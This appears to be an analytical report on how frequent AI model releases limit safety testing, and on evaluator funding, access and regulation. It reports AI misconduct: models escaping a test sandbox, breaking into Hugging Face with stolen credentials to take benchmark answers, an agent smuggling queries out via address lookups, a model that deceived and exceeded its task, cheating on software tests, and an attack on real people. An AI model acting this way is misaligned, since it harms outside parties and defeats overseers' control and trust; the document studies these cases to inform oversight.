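Past work also can't show what a model will do in situations that earlier models never encountered. Users give a more capable model different jobs, and a new product may let it run for longer or reach more systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, which then misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited use.

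## How release schedules change what gets tested

Even a good test can't inform a release decision if it takes too long. Its results may arrive after the developer has released the model, or even the next one.

A safety test can influence the decision to release a model only if it finishes before the release. If it finishes later, people are already using the model, though the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. If it finishes after the next model comes out, the result describes a superseded model. For example, suppose testers get a nearly finished model two weeks before its release, and the developer releases a new model every nine weeks. A test that starts when the testers get access has to finish within 14 days to affect the release and within 77 days to describe the current model.

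A trial result that arrives late is more useful if it shows that the old model is dangerous, because a stronger successor probably is too. The successor could still be dangerous if the old model proves harmless, so the developer would again have to compare the two models' scores on quick tests.

### Release dates and test lengths

The table lists the main models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The first gap for each company runs from its last main release of 2025.

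| Developer | Model | Date in 2026 | Days since previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 5 | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | July 9 (preview June 26) | 77 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22 | 19 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.6 | February 17 | 12 |
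| Anthropic | Mythos Preview | April 7 (partners only) | 49 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 9 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 42 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 5 | June 30 | 21 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | July 24 | 24 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 39 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 21 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 6 |

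The gaps between each company's most capable models are a fairer comparison, because a cheaper model doesn't replace the company's best one. Those gaps ranged from 49 to 84 days, with a median of 62, across the releases from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra and from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1. The next table compares that median with how long actual tests took. Except in the last row, the test times leave out recruitment and most of the preparation.

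| Test | Time taken | Share of a 62-day gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks, run on hundreds of machines | Hours | Under 2% |
| One attempt at a simulated network attack | About 10 hours | 0.7% |
| Astra's supervised attack on a browser | 41 hours | 3% |
| Apollo's tests of Astra | Three days | 5% |
| Anthropic's trial of protocol writing | Three or four days | 5% to 6% |
| Outside teams' search for GPT-5.6 jailbreaks | Over a month | Half or more |
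| Active Site's laboratory sessions | Eight weeks | 90% |
| Zhang and colleagues' written questions | Two months | Nearly all |
| Active Site's whole trial | Over a year | About six times |

Automated suites and short exercises with experts fit easily into a release schedule. A month-long search for jailbreaks fits only if the outside teams get the model well before release. The laboratory sessions would fit if the organisers had 150 novices ready on the day the model was finished. But to use the result in its release decision, the developer would have to delay the release for almost as long as a model normally remains the company's best.

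### What a delay costs

The cost of delay is what a developer loses for each day or week it holds back a release, including revenue from the new model and customers who move to a rival. In the earlier break-even calculation, this cost mattered far more than the experts' fees.

Developers don't publish how much revenue they lose by delaying a release. If a new model earned $2 million a day more than the one it replaced, delaying it eight weeks for laboratory sessions would cost $112 million in revenue, compared with $1.9 million for the trial itself. An automated suite that finishes overnight costs at most a day's extra revenue, and usually nothing, because the developer can run it while preparing the launch.

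Frequent releases make each week of testing more expensive relative to what a model will earn. A two-week delay removes 23% of the 62 days a model would spend as its developer's best, provided the next model still arrives on schedule. However, a developer that expects another model within weeks can skip a release altogether and lose comparatively little.

### Reports of shorter testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate o3, a reasoning model, after allowing six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

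Critics also complained about which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to test for misuse, such as making biological weapons, by fine-tuning models on custom data and hiring outside experts. It had reportedly run these tests only on older, less capable models. For example, the safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for a newer model. This would be expected if the tests took longer than the gaps between releases.

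Testers also evaluated checkpoints, versions of a model that OpenAI was still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Either could be right in a particular case, because a small late change to a model's training may alter what it refuses to do without affecting its knowledge of biology.

When accused of rushing its safety tests, OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This response is partly convincing. Experts tested early versions of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still changing the model, so "six months" probably covers development as well as testing, and programs can now do in hours some of what people did then. But automation speeds up only the tests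 that a program can run and score, not those in which novices spend eight weeks learning laboratory work.

By July 2026, testers were making the same complaint about developers other than OpenAI. Some told Axios that they now got days with new models instead of weeks, and that usage caps kept them from running large evaluations even in that time. The newspaper and Axios both relied mainly on testers' accounts, and neither counted how many evaluations had become shorter. In two documented examples, both from Astra's testing, Apollo had three days with the model and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not finish testing it as an agent.

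Anthropic described the same difficulty with laboratory trials when it announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, saying that stronger models arrive before such trials finish. This happened with Active Site's trial, which tested models from mid-2025. By the time the results came out in 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2.

### The breach of Hugging Face

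Developers do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI's first long interruption of 2026 began with an accident during an automated test.

In July, OpenAI was running the hacking benchmark ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. According to OpenAI (2026), it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the usual classifiers to measure their maximum capabilities. The test environment had no direct internet access and could only fetch software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and broke into further machines until they reached one with internet access. They identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a possible source of the benchmark's answers. They then used stolen credentials and more such flaws to break into the company's systems and take the answers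 from its database.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents escaped from the test environment and hundreds joined the attack. The accident harmed Hugging Face and showed that the models could attack a real company unaided, which a benchmark score could not have established.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 18 the company's largest planned training run was still on hold and many research jobs were waiting for more secure environments. It also reports that new monitoring of training and testing required roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great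 cost and delays to frontier research" without giving an amount. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said in an interview that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises that the company had shifted 5% to 10% of its computing resources away from training by late September.

The new controls failed within weeks. On September 20, an agent in an information-search test found that it could send queries to a public chatbot through the service that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. Kahn reports that OpenAI intended to resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red teaming of the test environment.

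These incidents strengthen the case for testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued in July that public release is no longer the main barrier to harm, because a capable misaligned model could already do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training. This would also lengthen *a*, the time available before release, so slower tests could finish. But the developer would go on to change the version they tested.

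### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI delayed Astra because of test results. On August 6, it concluded that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity, and it slowed development while it added safeguards and testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview for the same reason in April, but that model was already finished.

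OpenAI never announced Astra's original planned release date, but the finding can't have delayed the model by more than 28 days, since it came out on September 3. Even with the delay, OpenAI kept roughly to its usual pace. Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, and the median gap for the two companies' most capable models is 62 days. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use when customers run the model, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

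Anthropic launched Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach and before Astra's release. In August it also said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes a slow quarter more costly. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

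OpenAI gave up more with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, who said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back. OpenAI was responding to a finding about behaviour, whereas with the previous model the finding had been about capability. Press reports attribute the behaviour finding to internal testing, which could mean automated audits, staff working with the model, or both.

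*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the cancelled model was supposed to be a major improvement in working without human help. Cancelling it was easier because OpenAI could still sell the previous Astra, which was less than a month old, and had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna only six days earlier.

Researchers interviewed for the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision to halt. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix its cause. This matters for the schedule because the quickest way to get a withheld model released is to retrain it against the test it failed and run the test again. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's,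 University of London, noted that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 even though, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports, METR had caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. The problem was less clear-cut than the one with GPT-6.1 Astra, and METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI seemed able to detect such behaviour. But the contrast between the two decisions also suggests that the breach of Hugging Face made OpenAI more willing to delay.

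### Previews at the government's request

A developer can also get more time to test a model by releasing it to a few trusted partners first. They start paying for it and reporting problems while most potential attackers have no access.

The US government pushed both companies in this direction in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the government barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software flaws. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could give the same help. After working with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts, it restored both models on July 1, ending a 19-day suspension.

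On June 26, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and delayed the wider release at the government's request. It had already spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening the model's protections, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The public release followed 13 days later. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* says OpenAI reported fixing, before the public release, the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found in pre-release testing.

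Thirteen days is long enough to repeat every automated test suite and to have experts attack the safeguards several times, since AISI needed only hours to find its jailbreaks. That is much too short for a laboratory trial, and the month-long search by private teams would also have had to start earlier. The government was concerned about hacking, for which quick tests work comparatively well. A preview of the same length would have done little to resolve doubts about biology.

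OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default. Anthropic asked for a shared industry framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Both have a reasonable point about predictability. A developer that knows beforehand how long a review will last can schedule slow tests to fit it, and neither company could do that in June.

Anthropic voluntarily chose a longer restriction for Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first company to limit a new model in this way. Fable 5, the first model of the same class for the general public, came out 63 days after that limited release. That would have been just enough time for eight weeks of laboratory sessions, but they would have tested an earlier model than the one the public received.

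### Learning by releasing

David Robinson has made the most detailed criticism of OpenAI's pace by a former employee. He helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches in three and a half years. He resigned, and in October 2026 he published an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), his main objection is to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

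There is a good argument for iterative deployment, because developers discover some failures only in real use. One example is GPT-5.1's false claims to have run a search. Replay tests would have caught this failure, but they depend on records of real conversations. Frequent small releases also make comparisons between models more reliable, because each new model is similar to one that people have already used. A developer that waited two years between models would have more time to test each one, but would know less about how people were likely to use it.

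The argument works for mistakes that are small, visible and reversible. A developer can withdraw an assistant that deletes files, and the damage is limited to the people who used it in the meantime. It can't undo an epidemic, and it may never learn that a criminal had help from its model. OpenAI accepted this reasoning in July 2025, when it indefinitely postponed an open-weight model for more safety testing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that nobody can retract weights after release (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025). Robinson's criticism is therefore strongest for the dangers that capability thresholds cover. The Hugging Face breach strengthens it further, because trial and error harmed an outside company before any public release of the prototype.

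### Do deadlines determine the choice of test?

The testers who spoke to the Financial Times and Axios thought that release schedules changed what got tested, but they saw only part of each developer's work. The developers' own explanations are better evidence. OpenAI said its frequent releases were one reason for starting with automated tests, and Anthropic's remark was about a kind of trial that it had hoped would settle questions its quick tests could not.

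Frequent releases would favour automation even without time pressure, because they spread the fixed cost of an automated test suite over more models. A company that releases often but has plenty of time to test each model might still automate most of its testing to save money.

Comparing models released on similar schedules helps separate these explanations. Sonnet 5 received no expert biology testing, and Anthropic said this was because the model did not advance the frontier. Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Astra did receive expert testing, even though each came out within 12 weeks of its predecessor, so a crowded schedule evidently doesn't rule it out. But the testing was short. Exercises lasted 16 hours, Apollo had three days, and AISI's evaluation was unfinished. Developers seem to decide whether to involve experts based on how capable they expect a model to be, and a tight schedule seems to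 limit how long the experts can test it.

OpenAI slowed or stopped work in 2026 after a breach, a worrying capability result and a failed test of behaviour, so each time it already had evidence of a problem. Neither company is publicly known to have chosen that year to hold back a model that had passed its quick tests while it waited for a slow one. The closest case is the open-weight model of 2025, whose release would have been irreversible. Developers can evidently move deadlines, but they need a reason, and it usually has to come from the quick tests.

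There is reasonably good evidence that deadlines limit the length of expert tests and make laboratory trials impractical before a release. The evidence that deadlines make developers prefer automated tests in general is weaker, because cost and the model's expected capability would often lead to the same choice. Developers could settle the question by recording which tests they planned for each model, which they dropped, and why.

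## Who pays outside evaluators, and what access and law give them

Outside evaluators could run tests that are too slow for a developer's schedule, or check the judgements the developer made without those tests. They need money to do this, and before a release they also need the developer's permission to use the model.

### Fees, donations and taxes

Apollo Research generally asks to be paid fair market value for its work and refuses payment that depends on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It also doesn't accept separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluations.

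Apollo had found it hard to rely on philanthropy. In December 2024 it was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year, and its leaders spent much of their time raising funds, according to Apollo Research (2024). In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) explains that it didn't expect to meet the growing demand for evaluations as a non-profit. It now has investors and sells tools for monitoring AI agents, which gives it more capacity but may also create a new conflict of interest. It is looking for its first customers among leading builders and users of agents, who could include developers whose models it tests.

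METR relies on donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give it a significant amount of free tokens, which is valuable because a large agent test can cost thousands of dollars. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is among its funders. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising.

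British taxpayers fund AISI. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it tests. A government body can also use secret knowledge about weapons. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that this is why only governments can run national security evaluations. However, ministers control AISI's budget, and they may want AI companies to invest in Britain.

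AISI gets models before release by working with the companies, and its public funding gives it no right to test them. The Star reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026.

### Payment that doesn't depend on the result

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some assessors decline, and no payment depends on the findings.

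This rule removes the crudest incentive, but a larger one remains whenever the developer picks the evaluator, because the developer can choose someone else next time. Suppose a hypothetical evaluator earns $300,000 per model and normally has a 90% chance of being hired again each time. Once rehired, it can expect about ten more contracts, worth $3 million. If one harsh report lowers its chance of being rehired the next time from 90% to 70%, the report costs it $600,000 in expected income, twice its fee.

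Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises the issue on a larger scale. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator, which means that Accenture staff work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Faculty, which developed the ARES red-teaming tool and now belongs to Accenture, leads the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

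Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition, which Accenture appears to fail, is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

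### How access favours cheap tests

Before a release, outside researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer limits how much text the connection can handle, and the researchers quickly reach that limit, according to Axios. The limit affects some tests far more than others.

If four evaluators share equally, for three days, a connection that handles a million tokens a minute, each can use about 1.1 billion tokens. A 500-question exam at 1,200 tokens per question would take less than three minutes. One attempt at the simulated network attack that used 100 million tokens would take almost seven hours, so an evaluator could make ten attempts and do little else. Five attempts at each of a hundred hacking tasks would take 69 days if each attempt used 50 million tokens, which AISI found some tasks needed.

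The token cap hardly matters for manual red teaming, because an expert typing questions needs few tokens. The short testing window matters more, since specialists have to be free on those days. These limits most affect long agent tasks and adaptive attacks that need many queries.

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are ready for the public, and refusals may hide what these models can do. OpenAI provides versions without refusals, or lets testers read the model's reasoning, when it agrees that a test requires this.

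Outside evaluators cannot run some tests even with good access. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the major laboratories have the equipment to repeat that experiment. OpenAI instead had outside assessors review its methods and results over several weeks, and it changed the training process in response to their comments. The review cost much less than a second experiment would have, but the assessors relied on data that OpenAI had produced.

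### Permission that a developer can withdraw

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He thought this was why testing windows were short and connections were limited.

METR's own account supports him. In early 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The companies shared their most capable internal models and could not veto the public report, a clear improvement on earlier agreements. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any company could have left the project without the public knowing. METR offered this option because it needs good working relationships. For the same reason, it challenged relatively few redactions and avoided obvious comparisons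 between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

METR made these concessions even though it takes no money from developers, so replacing developers' fees with grants would not have prevented them. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice.

OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to protect confidential information and check facts. In one contract excerpt, the confidential information includes everything an assessor produces with an unreleased model and the terms of the contract. An assessor bound by that clause would need permission even to tell readers what restrictions it had worked under. OpenAI has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular, so the clause has not stopped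 critical research from appearing, but it makes it hard for outsiders to know what has gone unpublished.

Developers have serious reasons for these limits, since a version without refusals would be useful to criminals and training details would be useful to competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both misuse and competition as reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Outside testing can also be dangerous. During one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes one response, a system of six confidentiality levels that covers METR's funding and relations with companies as well as access to models.

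Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the test useless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the problem of protecting both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets "mutual privacy".

Developers may also limit access because they don't always think outside evaluators are worth the trouble. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quotes someone at a laboratory who called them "very slow" and said the company was far better at drawing out a model's capabilities. The company may well have been better at this, since its staff had more time with the model and better tools. But a developer that is skilled at testing can still be biased when it interprets the results.

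### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from environmental regulation. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. In a two-year experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants.

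At those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated the measurements at some plants, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives more than their skill. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

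The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the rechecks, or how much central payment would have achieved without random assignment or rechecks.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy in AI testing, since developers could pay into a fund that somebody else controls. Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had many auditors who could do the same job, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model for deception or biological risk, and they have different specialities. The fund could still choose the evaluator, or rotate the work among qualified organisations.

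Rechecks would work well for some AI tests. A second evaluator could rerun a fixed test suite on the same version of the model, or regrade a random sample of transcripts. Expert red teaming is harder to repeat because another expert would try different things, so the first expert's report could be right even if the second finds nothing. No instrument measures whether a model could help invent a new weapon, so for the gravest questions a recheck would compare one opinion with another.

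Gujarat's auditors also had legal backing, which no fund can provide. The law required the audits, and the reports went to a regulator that could punish or close a plant. The plants presumably cleaned up because they feared the regulator. An accurate report on an AI model will have less effect if the developer can ignore it.

The Gujarat experiment shows how badly reporting can fail when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. It gives no estimate of how often such failures happen in AI, and nothing suggests that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did.

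### What the rules require

The European Union has the strongest requirement. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act also applies to developers that don't sign. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

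Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if they searched early enough, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. They can also skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. To show this, the developer must find no sign of new risks, and the model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks. A developer can therefore use quick automated tests to avoid an outside evaluation, by the same reasoning that Anthropic applied to Sonnet 5.

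When the code requires an outside evaluation, it doesn't require humans to do the probing. It mentions question sets, red teaming and uplift trials as possible methods. Developers must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A fixed set of tests couldn't meet that requirement, but an automated attacker perhaps could.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, unless its own framework promises otherwise. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar after amendments brought it closer to California's law.

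Anthropic's policy goes further than the American laws, but only in unusual cases. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that an independent party must review a risk report if Anthropic has significantly redacted it and the model is "highly capable", meaning that it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in strategically important fields. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. An outside party also checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but this check doesn't test any model.

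The company has done more than this requires, including having METR review several risk reports. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that there were too few established organisations for broader review. They reply that a commitment to use such organisations would have helped to create them.

| Rule | Must outsiders evaluate a model? | Can automated tests alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
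| EU code of practice | Yes for models with systemic risk, with two exceptions | Possibly, since outside evaluators may use automated methods; quick benchmarks also help a developer qualify for an exception |
| California's SB 53 | No, but the developer must disclose their role | Yes, unless its own framework promises more |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, disclosure as in California | Yes, on the same condition |
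| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | No, but outsiders must review some redacted risk reports | Yes |

### Pooled money, guaranteed access and earlier testing

Paying evaluators from a pool would stop their findings from affecting their future income, provided that the developers don't choose who gets the money. The pool need not be large. OpenAI and Anthropic made 17 main releases in the first nine months of 2026. If an expert campaign costs $500,000, as in the earlier hypothetical example, running one for every release would have cost $8.5 million. Anthropic has pledged to spend at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. With spending on that scale, there would be enough money but a shortage of qualified people and access.

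Guaranteed access would help evaluators that already have independent funding, such as METR and AISI. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose what access they had. Those are good conditions, but a useful minimum would also specify the number of days, the token budget and whether the evaluator gets a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. An evaluator with a right to test a model could still be limited to exams if the developer allowed it only three days and a shared connection.

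Recent agreements give outside evaluators some access and independence. In October 2026, six METR staff began working in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. According to Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian report on the agreement, Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand and can't veto publication. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

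Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. The revocable authority is a stronger objection than the social ties, because METR could reassign staff with conflicts but can't give itself a legal right to continue evaluating Anthropic.

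Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo wants outsiders to test models during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't examine with access to the model alone. If the finished model recognises tests, records from its training may reveal more than its answers do. AISI has suggested a less intrusive version, with testers returning whenever a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks or its developer significantly changes it after release.

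This proposal is the most demanding for developers, since Apollo Research itself says that inspecting the later stages of training requires access to some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world. OpenAI has agreed to a limited trial, and in November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining training, tests and internal use.

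OpenAI can redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that these terms fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September.
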